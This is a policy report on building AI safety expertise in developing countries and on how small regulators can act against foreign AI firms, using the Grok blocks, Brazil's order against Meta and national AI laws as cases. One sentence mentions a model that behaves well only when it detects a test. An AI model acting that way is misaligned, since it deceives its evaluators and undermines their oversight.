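A 2026 hackathon in Bogotá, one of 17 local sites in an event run by Apart Research, is a useful comparison because it left almost no time for teaching. According to *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, 179 people applied and 33 turned up. Most of those who submitted a report had never done AI safety research. After one weekend, the site had earned 4 of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions given across 216 entries. Good mentors may have helped, but the result suggests that much of what fellows produce in three months reflects abilities they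 already had when they arrived.

Organisers often try to estimate a programme's effect by asking participants what they would have done without it. At the latest Condor Camp in Brazil, 82 per cent said they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes otherwise. Carreras con Impacto, which mentors Latin American students on global catastrophic risks, reported in 2024 that 72.7 per cent of its mentees would not have carried out their projects without the programme, a figure consistent with eight people out of eleven. Students can reliably say whether they had heard of the subject before, but they can't know whether a lecturer or a different programme would have drawn them in a year later. They may also want to be kind to people who have just helped them.

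One result of the Latin American programme is easier to check. Two of its first mentees co-founded an AI safety group in Colombia, and what appears to be the same group covered a small part of the Bogotá hackathon's costs two years later.

### When trained researchers leave

A Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk in Bogotá by video, and three mentors advised the teams online from Europe. Without moving home, emigrants can also recommend students for jobs, review their papers or explain to a ministry what a foreign company will and won't disclose. The prospect of a job abroad may also persuade more students to take up the subject, including some who never leave.

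These benefits are small compared with the loss of a full-time colleague. A country can't run a testing programme on one weekend of mentoring a year, and help from abroad depends on goodwill, which may fade as people get busier. The people who leave are often the ones who could have trained the next group, so a poor country can lose future experts as well as current ones.

Remote work makes it harder to say who has left. An Argentine who tests models for an American company from Buenos Aires can teach at the university there, but she may be no more available to test the health ministry's chatbot than if she lived in California. A Kenyan who works on African purchasing rules at an institute in London may do more for Kenya's regulators than the Argentine does for Argentina's. A count of "people who stayed" should therefore record what people work on and for whom, as well as where they live.

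### The missing jobs

Most organisers who discuss the obstacles to local careers describe a shortage of salaries. Sixteen volunteers run the Buenos Aires hub. Its funding contracts don't allow spending on salaries, so its directors have paid part-time staff with their own money. They estimate that a senior full-time employee there would cost $3,000 a month. The cost of one Cape Town fellowship would pay for such an employee for nearly seven months.

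The organiser of a hackathon in Bogotá, who already had a full-time job, concluded that the work had been limited by organisers' time, not by talent or money. The hackathon had cost only about $104 per participant because nobody paid for that time. But the organiser then asked for funding to do the work full-time, so money was a constraint, at least for salaries.

Participants seem to become more aware of the funding problem as they learn more. Before Condor Camp's week in South Africa in November 2024, five participants named funding as a barrier to entering the field, and ten did afterwards. A third of the 24 later applied for entry-level positions, including Impact Academy's fellowship abroad, so a local camp can be a first step towards leaving. But others founded AI safety groups at two South African universities, so some of the camp's effect stayed in the region.

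The Cape Town organisers say demand for AI safety researchers is growing at three South African universities, though they don't say how many posts there are. The University of Cape Town's AI safety hub and Kenya's testing team are probably too small to hire many former fellows.

One way around the shortage is to train people who already have jobs. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* names four researchers for a three-month fellowship on AI governance. One is a senior officer at Ghana's National Identification Authority, another works at the Zimbabwe Human Rights Commission, and the other two hold research posts at a South African university. If the Ghanaian officer learns how an identity system can wrongly exclude people, he can apply that at work immediately. This approach would miss talented people too young to have such jobs. Most of the four also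 study law or institutions, so a country would still need other ways to train people who can test models. But for a small regulator, it is probably the safest use of a limited training budget.

A government could also make its fellows promise to work in the country for two years or repay the money. I doubt this would help much. Collecting $9,000 from someone in another country would be difficult, and the promise makes no sense unless the country has a job for the fellow.

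### How to find out

Rich-country programmes already do some of the necessary follow-up. MATS, which trains researchers in Berkeley and London, surveyed and interviewed scholars about five months after a 2024 extension of its programme, and reported that 75 per cent had published their results in some form. That is long enough to see whether a project led to a paper, but too soon to tell whether a scholar will build a career in a particular place.

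To find out whether fellowships build lasting local expertise, an evaluator would contact every fellow after one, two and five years and record which country they live in, who employs them and where, who pays their salary, and how much of their work concerns the region's own problems. The evaluator should not work for the programme and should report how many fellows did not reply.

She would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they are the best guide to what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Better still, organisers could identify twenty finalists whom they cannot confidently rank and choose ten of them by lottery. Any later difference between the two groups would then be due to the fellowship or to chance.

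If five of ten fellows and three of ten runners-up were working in the region after two years, chance would be hard to rule out as the explanation. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 50 per cent and 30 per cent, an evaluator would need roughly 90 fellows and 90 runners-up. Three programmes the size of those in Cape Town, Buenos Aires and Manila could reach that total in two or three years if they asked the same questions and pooled the answers. They would have to use the application form to ask every applicant for permission to stay in touch, because people who have been turned down rarely answer an unexpected survey.

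## Which existing legal powers can a small regulator use on foreign AI companies?

A trained evaluator who joins a regulator in Kampala or Accra will probably have no AI law to enforce, but she will have older laws on personal data, consumer protection, telecoms, public purchasing and banking. Regulators in several developing economies have already used some of these laws against foreign technology companies. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked an AI chatbot in January 2026, and both had agreed to restore access by the start of February, after its owner promised changes. Nigeria's fines on Meta took much longer, and the government later dropped one of them.

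### Who has to obey

| Power | Who must obey | What the authority has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection order | The company that decides how to use personal data | A likely breach of the data law | Hard to enforce on a company with nothing in the country |
| Consumer or competition fine | The company that runs the service | Unfair, misleading or discriminatory treatment of customers | Years of investigation and appeals |
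| Telecoms blocking | Local internet providers | Illegal content | Cuts off lawful users, and governments can misuse it |
| Purchasing conditions | The supplier, under its contract | Nothing, since a ministry is free not to buy | Covers only what the state buys |
| Sector licence | The local bank, lender or hospital | A breach of the licence or its rules | Covers only licensed businesses |

Blocking and licensing depend much less on the size of the country than data orders and fines do, because they work through local companies. A developer in California can ignore a letter from a small regulator, but a local mobile operator or bank would lose its licence if it did.

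A central bank can regulate how a lender uses a foreign model to score loan applicants, even though it has no authority over the company that trained the model. It can order the lender to explain each refusal, keep records and switch the model off if it treats people unfairly. If the developer won't supply the information the lender needs, the lender has to find another developer. India's central bank already takes this approach to outsourced computing in general. Its 2023 directions hold banks responsible for work they give to outside suppliers, and require their contracts to give the central bank access to the suppliers' records. Danish recommends targeted rules of this kind for high-impact industries, as one part of a "smart mix" of regulation. They would not protect a trader who takes financial advice from a free chatbot on her own phone.

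### Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. By early January 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It wanted technical safeguards and moderation that would keep Grok within Malaysian law, according to its statement, as reported by Bernama. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and grossly offensive material sent over a network. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mostly about its tools for reporting bad images, which users can report only after someone has made them. The regulator found the replies inadequate because they did not address the risks in Grok's design.

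The block began on Sunday 11 January. The MCMC told internet providers to cut off Grok on websites and mobile apps, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, which also mentions 17 reports or complaints. Two days later the regulator said it would take legal action against both companies, according to a press report in LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). Officials met X on 21 January and restored access on 23 January, 12 days after the block began, once X had confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)).

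Indonesia had suspended Grok a day earlier, on 10 January, under a 2020 ministerial regulation. Article 9 requires online services to ensure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision, said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026).

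X eventually sent the Indonesian ministry a written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse. On 31 January, Sabar said the ministry would restore access on that condition, calling the letter a basis for evaluation and "not the end of the monitoring process" (MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026)). The ministry planned to test X's measures and could block Grok again, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*.

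The blocks were only part of the reason for X's changes. The Philippines also blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. India got results with a warning, after which government sources said X had accepted its mistake and about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). X announced new limits on editing pictures of real people in mid-January, while both Southeast Asian blocks were still in force. Because so many governments acted in the same fortnight, nobody can say what Malaysia would have achieved alone.

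Malaysia's announcement also relied on X's word that the safeguards worked. A regulator can check this cheaply by asking a few staff to submit their own photographs with requests in Malay and English. According to a 2026 technical note by Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), its own inspectors had repeatedly tested Grok and found problems that fell under the country's 2018 data protection law.

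### Meta's training data in Brazil

The ANPD had used the same law on an AI developer before. On 22 May 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so it could train its AI models on what people posted on Facebook and Instagram, excluding private messages. Meta paused the plan in Europe on 14 June after the Irish regulator objected, according to *O caso ANPD v. Meta* (Lima and Augustini). The new policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June. That day, the Brazilian consumer group Idec sent a formal notice citing the European pause (Idec, 2024).

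On 2 July, six days later, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop. It used a preventive measure, which lets it halt something that may cause serious and irreparable harm while the full investigation continues. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the four likely breaches that the authority found:

- Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in the data, which the law does not accept for sensitive information such as religion or sexuality, and people who had posted family photographs years earlier could not have expected this use.
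- It had not told Brazilian users clearly about the change.
- It made refusing difficult.
- It had not shown that the training was in the best interests of children whose data it would use.

Opting out took eight steps in Brazil and three clicks in Europe, where Meta had also told users about the change by email and in its apps. This made the Brazilian regulator's work easier, because it could ask for something Meta had already built for Europe.

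Meta called the order a "setback for innovation", according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*, and asked the ANPD to reconsider. The authority refused on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but it gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped. On 30 August it lifted the suspension after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing began and to make refusing simpler for both users and non-users. Meta could not train on data from anyone under 18.

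The penalty for disobeying the order was 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day. Meta earned that much in under two seconds in 2024, when its revenue was roughly $164 billion, so the fine can hardly explain why it complied. Facebook's 102 million users in Brazil are a better explanation. Another is that the order named Meta's Brazilian subsidiary, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024).

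The decisions had a useful but modest effect. Adults got clearer notice and an easier way to opt out, and Meta could continue training on their posts. The decisions did not settle whether Meta had trained on Brazilian posts before July or what would happen to any such data. That matters because a developer can't simply delete a photograph from a trained model.

The ANPD acted quickly because the law let it issue an interim order. Its ordinary cases can be very slow. It opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of personal data, including children's, in March 2021 and was still deciding the company's appeal in 2026. A small country that already has a data protection law should check whether its regulator can issue interim orders. If it can't, a short amendment would add that power.

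### Two Nigerian fines on Meta

Nigeria's cases against Meta are the best African evidence of what happens when a regulator fines a very large foreign technology company, although they were about privacy and unfair treatment of users, not AI safety.

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) announced an investigation of WhatsApp in May 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upholds FCCPC's ruling against Meta and WhatsApp*. The inquiry took 38 months, and the country's data protection commission took part. In July 2024 the FCCPC fined Meta $220 million. Its order listed five violations and required Meta to obey Nigerian law and stop exploiting consumers (JURIST, *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations*, 2024).

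Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal. On 25 April 2025 the tribunal upheld the commission on nearly every point, according to the regulator (FCCPC, *Violations*, 2025). It set aside only one order, for lack of a legal basis (ITEdgeNews, *Nigerian tribunal upholds $220m fine against Meta over data privacy*). Meta had 60 days to pay the fine and another $35,000 in costs (Onyekachi, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*, 2025), but it is unclear whether it has paid. Meta had said the fine could threaten its ability to keep operating in Nigeria (Techpoint Africa, 2025), although the sum was about half a day of its worldwide revenue.

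The data protection commission fared worse. In September 2023 it began its own investigation into advertising that tracked people's behaviour without their explicit consent. On 18 February 2025 it fined Meta $32.8 million and issued eight corrective orders under the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023. Meta went to court, but the two sides settled on 30 October and a judge in Abuja adopted the settlement on 3 November, according to allAfrica's *Meta Settles With Nigerian Govt Out of Court*. The terms of the settlement did not become public at the time.

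The Nigerian commission gave up its $32.8 million fine against Meta, according to certified court copies cited in Premium Times' *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). In return, Meta promised to pay the commission's legal fees and to "use its best endeavours" to improve its data practices, Marketing Edge reports. The settlement also released Meta from all claims from the investigation. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that setting aside the original orders left Meta's commitments with little force. Some reports, such as PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million*, gave the impression that Meta had paid the fine.

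An African regulator can therefore investigate a company of Meta's size, fine it and win on appeal. The tribunal's judgment will also help in the next case, because it confirms that the FCCPC may act on data privacy even where another regulator has authority. But the investigation and appeal took almost four years, and a fine that slow would come too late to protect a clinic's patients if its chatbot were giving wrong doses.

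### Could a country of five million people do this?

All of these regulators relied on duties that existed before the disputed conduct. Malaysia's section 233 dates from 1998, long before chatbots could edit a photograph to make someone appear naked. Older laws help much less with risks from the models themselves. Few countries have an offence that would cover releasing a model like Mythos, or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A regulator also cannot block a model with published weights once people have downloaded it.

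The Indonesian and Malaysian regulators also had large markets behind them, with more than 280 million and about 35 million people respectively. Mauritania, with about five million people, could order its internet providers to block Grok just as quickly, and this would give people there some protection. But X might not bother to meet the regulator, so a block meant to be temporary could last for years. Schools and small businesses with lawful uses would lose the service, and determined abusers could still get around the block.

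A fine would be harder still. Nigeria's $220 million fine was slightly less than a dollar per Nigerian, so at the same rate a country of five million would impose a fine of just under $5 million. Four investigators at $40,000 a year would cost about $507,000 over 38 months, and the fine would far exceed that cost if the company paid. But American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines. To collect from a company that refused to pay, the regulator would need the company to have a local subsidiary, bank account or advertising income within reach of the regulator's own courts.

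A small regulator's best approach is probably to wait until a bigger authority wins a concession, then write to the company and ask for the same terms within 30 days. This should take one official a week or two, since the bigger authority has already done the investigation. The company has already built the feature, so extending it to another country takes little work. If it refused, it would have to explain publicly why children in one country deserve less protection than those in another. Brazil did something similar when it compared Meta's opt-out with the European one. The company would find it harder to refuse if neighbouring regulators made the request together.

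Acting after a larger regulator works only for harms that larger countries care about. Larger regulators are unlikely to demand that AI companies give better answers in Luganda or Hassaniya Arabic, so a small state has to rely on its own procurement and licensing powers for such problems.

### Four conditions for a ministry's contract

Suppose the welfare ministry is buying its benefits assistant from a local company that builds on a foreign model. Four conditions would cover the worst risks, and they fit on one page:

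- Before payment, the supplier hands over test results for the exact version on sale, in every language the public will use, and lets the ministry repeat the tests.
- The supplier reports any serious failure within 72 hours of learning about it, including failures at other customers.
- Anyone whom the system helps to refuse can have a named official reconsider the case, and the supplier keeps the records that the official will need.
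- The ministry can leave without penalty if the supplier breaks a condition or the developer changes or withdraws the model. It gets its data back in a form that another company can use.

The local company has a reason to ask the developer in California for test results before it bids, because under this contract it loses the business if its choice of developer goes wrong. It can't force the developer to disclose anything, though. The ministry can't realistically use its right to leave the contract if nobody can process benefits without the software, so it should keep enough trained staff and paper forms to run the service by hand for a few weeks.

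Some of these duties are already law in developing economies. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a company that handles data for someone else to report a breach within 48 hours where practicable. It also lets people ask for a new decision when a computer alone made one that significantly affects them. Brazil's data protection law also lets people request a review of automated decisions. A contract would extend these duties to failures that are not data breaches, such as a wrong dose, and to decisions that an official signs without properly checking.

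Rich countries have used more of the list. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions keeps the government's right to access and test proprietary systems, and requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. Amsterdam wrote standard terms that oblige suppliers to explain how their algorithms work, and a group backed by the European Commission later used them as the basis for model clauses for public buyers across Europe. The EU's Data Act lets cloud customers switch supplier with no more than two months' notice.

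None of these was drafted with low-resource languages in mind, so a Ugandan ministry would have to write the first condition itself or wait for the purchasing guidelines that the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has planned. No well-documented contract from a developing economy seems to combine all four conditions. They may raise the price or deter some bidders, which is worth accepting for a benefits system, but the right to leave may be enough for low-risk software.

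### Can a government be trusted with blocking?

Governments have used blocking against their critics as well as against harmful products. In 2015 the same Malaysian regulator blocked Sarawak Report, a website exposing theft from 1MDB, a state investment fund. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months in 2021 and 2022, after the company deleted a post by the president, and West Africa's regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. The Indonesian regulation behind the Grok block covers material that causes public anxiety and disturbs public order, which could include legitimate journalism. Even ANTARA (2026), Indonesia's state news agency, writes that the regulation gives the government "broad authority" to restrict platforms.

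Chatbots make the danger worse because people ask them about politics. A company that promises to obey local law to get its service restored might stop producing the sexual images, but it might also stop answering questions about a minister's property. If the promise is secret, outsiders can't tell what the company agreed to.

The Manila Principles, which civil-society groups proposed in 2015, set out safeguards for orders to remove or block online content. They call for an independent court to approve restrictions, for orders that are clear and no broader than necessary, and for openness about what governments have demanded. Applied to AI, these safeguards would limit orders to a short, closed list of grounds, such as sexual images made without consent, child abuse and fraud. The regulator would have to ask the company to disable the harmful feature before blocking the whole service, and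 would publish its reasons, the company's promises and the results of its own tests.

Malaysia's handling of Grok meets part of this standard. The regulator gave notice twice, named the law, said what X had to do and left the rest of X available. Brazil's authority was more open, publishing the vote behind its order with numbered reasons that lawyers could challenge, but neither regulator went to a judge before acting.

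Requiring a court order in advance could leave victims waiting for weeks in a country with slow courts. A better rule would let the regulator block a service immediately, but the block would end after seven days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Malaysia would have had to defend its decision in court by 18 January, five days before it restored access to Grok.

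## Can a country with few regulators enforce a dedicated AI law?

A country that can spare about a dozen officials could enforce much of a dedicated AI law, as long as companies classify their own products and the officials concentrate on complaints and the riskiest systems. Viet Nam and Peru already have such laws, but neither is publicly known to have punished a company under its law. Brazil's bill has stalled in its lower house, and India has so far relied on voluntary guidelines.

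### How much work each kind of law creates

A broad AI law puts heavier duties on systems that could do more harm. Someone has to classify each system, review the documents for the dangerous ones, inspect them in use and hear complaints. A narrow law bans or regulates a few named harms, such as sexual deepfakes or loan refusals that no person has reviewed, and officials act mostly on complaints. Voluntary guidance describes good practice and leaves any punishment to the regulators that enforce existing laws.

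Suppose companies in a medium-sized country notify the state of 500 risky systems a year, 100 of them high-risk, and an official works 1,600 hours a year. The times per case are rough estimates, and the number of cases is in brackets.

| Task | Hours per case | Broad law | Narrow law | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that notifications are complete | 2 | 1,000 (500) | None | None |
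| Review files on high-risk systems | 40 | 4,000 (100) | None | None |
| Inspect systems in use | 120 | 6,000 (50) | 1,200 (10) | Left to existing regulators |
| Handle complaints and incidents | 8 | 3,200 (400) | 1,600 (200) | Left to existing regulators |
| Write and explain the rules | – | 3,200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 17,400 hours, or 11 people | 3,600 hours, or 2 to 3 people | 1,600 hours, or 1 person |

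Eleven people at $40,000 each would cost $440,000 a year, which most governments could afford. Finding them is harder, because reviews and inspections take 10,000 of the hours, enough to occupy six people who know how to evaluate an AI system. A country with only 20 such people would be using almost a third of them. Guidance appears to need little staff time partly because the table leaves out the work it creates for the central bank, the health regulator and the consumer authority.

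Who classifies the systems matters even more. If 5,000 systems were on sale and officials spent eight hours classifying each one, the work would take 25 people a year. Companies can classify their own systems, but some will call a high-risk product medium-risk to avoid the extra duties, so officials still need time for spot checks.

### Viet Nam

Viet Nam's National Assembly passed a broad AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems before release, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They must notify the science ministry if a system is high-risk, meaning it could do significant harm to life, health or rights, or medium-risk, meaning it could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

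The law also limits how much the state has to inspect. High-risk systems get periodic inspections. For medium-risk systems, officials can rely on reports, random samples or outside assessors. They look at low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. The authorities can order a company to suspend or recall a system that causes a serious incident.

Foreign companies must name a legal contact in Viet Nam for any high-risk system they provide there. Some high-risk systems will need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessor before launch, and their foreign providers must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country. These rules give the ministry a local contact to send orders to, which small regulators often lack for companies abroad.

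Another provision needs no inspectors. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must pay compensation, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A hospital that might have to pay for a chatbot's mistake has good reason to demand test results before buying. But the patient still needs a working court, and the hospital may struggle to recover anything from a company in California.

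The law does little to address the risks of AI models themselves. An implementing decree applies the risk grades to AI systems and covers a model only when it is part of one, according to VnEconomy's *Phân loại 3 mức độ rủi ro của hệ thống AI*. A hospital chatbot, for example, gets a risk grade, but the frontier model behind it does not get its own. That may be sensible for a ministry that could not test the frontier model anyway.

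The size of the fines is still uncertain. An earlier draft allowed fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue for the previous year, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The final law sets no such limit and leaves the government to decide administrative penalties. In November the government capped fines in the digital technology industry at 200 million dong, or about $7,600, for an organisation, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

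Those fines apply from 22 December. Báo Mới's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists offences such as cheating to obtain subsidies for AI data centres and using digital products to harm people's health. The list does not include failing to classify an AI system or notify the ministry, so the decree may not cover the AI law's main duties. If later fines are equally small, a large foreign company will worry much more about the power to suspend its product than about the fines.

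Money for enforcement is also hard to find in public documents. A draft decree would give a national AI development fund an initial 1 trillion dong (about $38 million), according to TechNode Global. The law directs the fund to prioritize infrastructure, research, companies and training, and does not mention inspectors.

The science ministry leads but shares the work with other ministries and provincial governments. Dân trí's *Đề xuất Bộ Công an chủ trì xử lý các sự cố* reports that a draft decree from early 2026 would have the police ministry handle serious incidents that appear to affect national security or public order. Using the police reduces the need for new staff, but "public order" is a broad category that a government could use against a chatbot that criticises officials.

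### Peru and Brazil

Peru passed its AI law in 2023 and gave the government 90 working days to write the implementing rules. The deadline expired that November, according to La Cámara's *Publican proyecto de reglamento de ley* (2024). The prime minister's office, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, published the rules as a decree in September 2025, almost two years late.

Peru's AI rules prohibit some uses (such as giving a machine the capacity to kill on its own), allow high-risk uses under certain conditions, and treat all others as acceptable, according to Hiperderecho's *IA en el Peru Reglamento listo datos pendientes* (2025). Developers of high-risk systems must keep records and ensure human oversight. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissal, according to DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*.

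Peru's digital government secretariat, in the prime minister's office, leads the work. The agencies involved have to pay for it from their own budgets, according to Andina's *Peru* (2025). An agency with no AI specialist will therefore probably go on without one.

Peru's law also seems to have no penalties of its own. A bill published by the Congreso de la República would let sector authorities inspect for breaches and punish them under their existing rules. This would suit a state with few specialists. The labour inspectorate, for example, already visits employers and could check whether a person reviews a hiring system's decisions.

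Peru's rules took effect on 22 January 2026, and different sectors and public bodies have one to four years to comply, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). If those periods run from that date, the earliest deadline is in January 2027.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would also regulate AI systems by degree of risk. It would ban abusive practices and guarantee people an explanation of automated decisions, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* (2026). The version the Senate approved in December 2024 would have the ANPD, the data protection authority that stopped Meta's AI training, coordinate other regulators. It would also allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach.

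Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, promised a vote in June 2026 (Correio Braziliense, *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs*, 2026). He then postponed it to seek an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for the lead deputy's opinion (The Rio Times, *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

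If the lower house changes the text, the Senate has to consider it again. Most of the law would start to apply 730 days after publication, so even a law published in January 2027 would have little effect before January 2029.

Brazil's lower house has moved faster on other technology bills. In June a committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). On 3 December the full house voted 311 to 160 to give the competition authority new powers over the largest digital platforms, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026). That bill now goes to the Senate. It would add a specialist unit to the competition authority, which already has staff and a tribunal.

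### India's guidelines

India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 instead of a law. They rely on existing statutes, including those on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Guidelines*. The government therefore doesn't have to build a new regulator, but the categories in older laws don't always fit AI. For example, the main information technology act dates from 2000, and it is unclear how its definitions apply to the developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it.

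India's AI guidelines are not binding and do not recommend a separate AI law in the short term (Bahukhandi, *AI Regulation In India*, 2026), so any penalties have to come from existing laws. In April 2026 the IT ministry set up a group to coordinate AI policy across ministries and a committee of experts to advise it (Mint, *AI governance*, 2026). Sector regulators are adding their own guidance, including draft guidelines that the telecoms regulator published on 30 October (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

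India may not stay with guidelines for long. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that within weeks of its creation, the coordinating group was preparing to call for a single legal framework for AI companies. By September the government was saying that India might need a dedicated law, according to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026).

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised on 8 October to release a consultation paper within a month. The paper was still overdue in early December, and the ministry gave developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Guidelines are easier to revise than a statute, which is a fair argument for having started with them when the technology is changing this quickly.

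### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill combines broad regulation with criminal offences. It would create an AI commissioner, four risk grades and a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use, according to *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* (2026). Someone who used AI to make harmful or misleading content could face a fine of 5 million shillings, about $39,000, and two years in prison.

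The register is the most useful part for a small regulator. Journalists and charities could use it to find out which systems make decisions about people, and do some of the checking that the commissioner lacks the staff to do. The new commissioner is harder to justify. Critics point out that Kenya already has data protection and communications regulators, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026).

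A Kenyan Senate committee rejected the country's AI bill in October because its penalties and compliance rules could hold back local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wants Kenya to finish its national AI policy before it legislates. Orembo (2026) had also warned in May, in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, that the bill was getting ahead of the policy it should be based on. The bill was listed for a second reading in the Senate on 26 November, but no result was public by 1 December (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

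Nigeria's bill would include AI rules in a wider law on the digital economy and put an existing agency, NITDA, which oversees information technology, in charge of them. According to *Nigeria Moves to Approve Landmark Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, developers would need a licence or registration before releasing a system, and systems in finance and public administration would need yearly audits. Fines could reach 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2 per cent of a provider's yearly revenue.

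Licensing takes much more work than registration because an official must approve each system before it goes on sale. Reviewing 500 applications at 40 hours each would occupy more than 12 people for a year, while registration could take a clerk two hours per system. Any delay in licensing would also hold up harmless products along with dangerous ones.

Nigerian lawmakers had expected to pass the bill by March 2026. In June, Godwin Agaba Ochube wrote in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) that the country still had no binding AI statute. In July, the bill's supporters promised that it would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill has since passed into law.

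| Country | Position in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Main penalty | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | Law in force | Science ministry, with other ministries and provinces | Suspension or recall; size of fines unclear | March 2026 for new systems; March or September 2027 for older ones |
| Peru | Law and rules in force | Digital government secretariat | Apparently none of its own | Over one to four years |
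| Brazil | Bill in the lower house | ANPD and sector regulators | 50 million reais per breach | Mostly two years after publication |
| India | Voluntary guidelines | Existing regulators | Those in existing laws | No dates |
| Kenya | Bill, opposed by a committee | New AI commissioner | 5 million shillings and two years in prison | Not law |
| Nigeria | Bill, passage unconfirmed | NITDA | 10 million naira or 2 per cent of revenue | Not confirmed as law |

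### Copying the EU AI Act

Viet Nam took many of the concepts in its AI law from the European Union's AI Act, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. There are good reasons to copy the Act. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe will have to write a technical file, keep logs and manage risks there, so it can meet a similar duty elsewhere at little extra cost. Lawyers and consultants already know the terms, and a Vietnamese company that wants to export to Europe has to learn only one set of rules.

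The EU AI Act depends on organisations that many poorer countries don't have. National authorities can take a product off the market, accredited assessors check some products before sale, and standards bodies turn vague requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy into specifications a company can test against. A parliament can copy the law's duties quickly, but training assessors may take years. If Viet Nam requires a certificate for a product and nobody in the country is qualified to issue it, the ministry will have to keep the product off the market, let it through unchecked or accept a foreign certificate.

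Duties copied from elsewhere can also fall on the wrong company. HapaKenya reports critics' concern that Kenyan developers who build on models such as GPT or Llama could not supply the audit trails the bill requires. The Kenyan startup faces the penalty even though the model's foreign developer has most of that information.

A country can keep the useful parts of Europe's approach and change the rest. Pattanaik recommends that India grade AI systems by risk as Europe does, learn from Europe's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Holding the state to that standard matters a great deal where people mostly encounter AI through a welfare office or the police. Viet Nam's law already holds officials responsible for decisions they make with AI, and requires public bodies to report on the likely effects of their high-risk systems.

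Waiting also has advantages. A country that legislates in 2029 can see which European duties worked, and standards and trained assessors may exist by then. But the harms continue in the meantime, and a government can keep postponing the law for years. Kenya's committee has a better case for waiting than Brazil's lower house, because the committee has named the document it wants first. A small state could also pass the duties it can already enforce, such as human review and incident reporting, and add certification once someone is available to do it.

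### Accepting documents from larger markets

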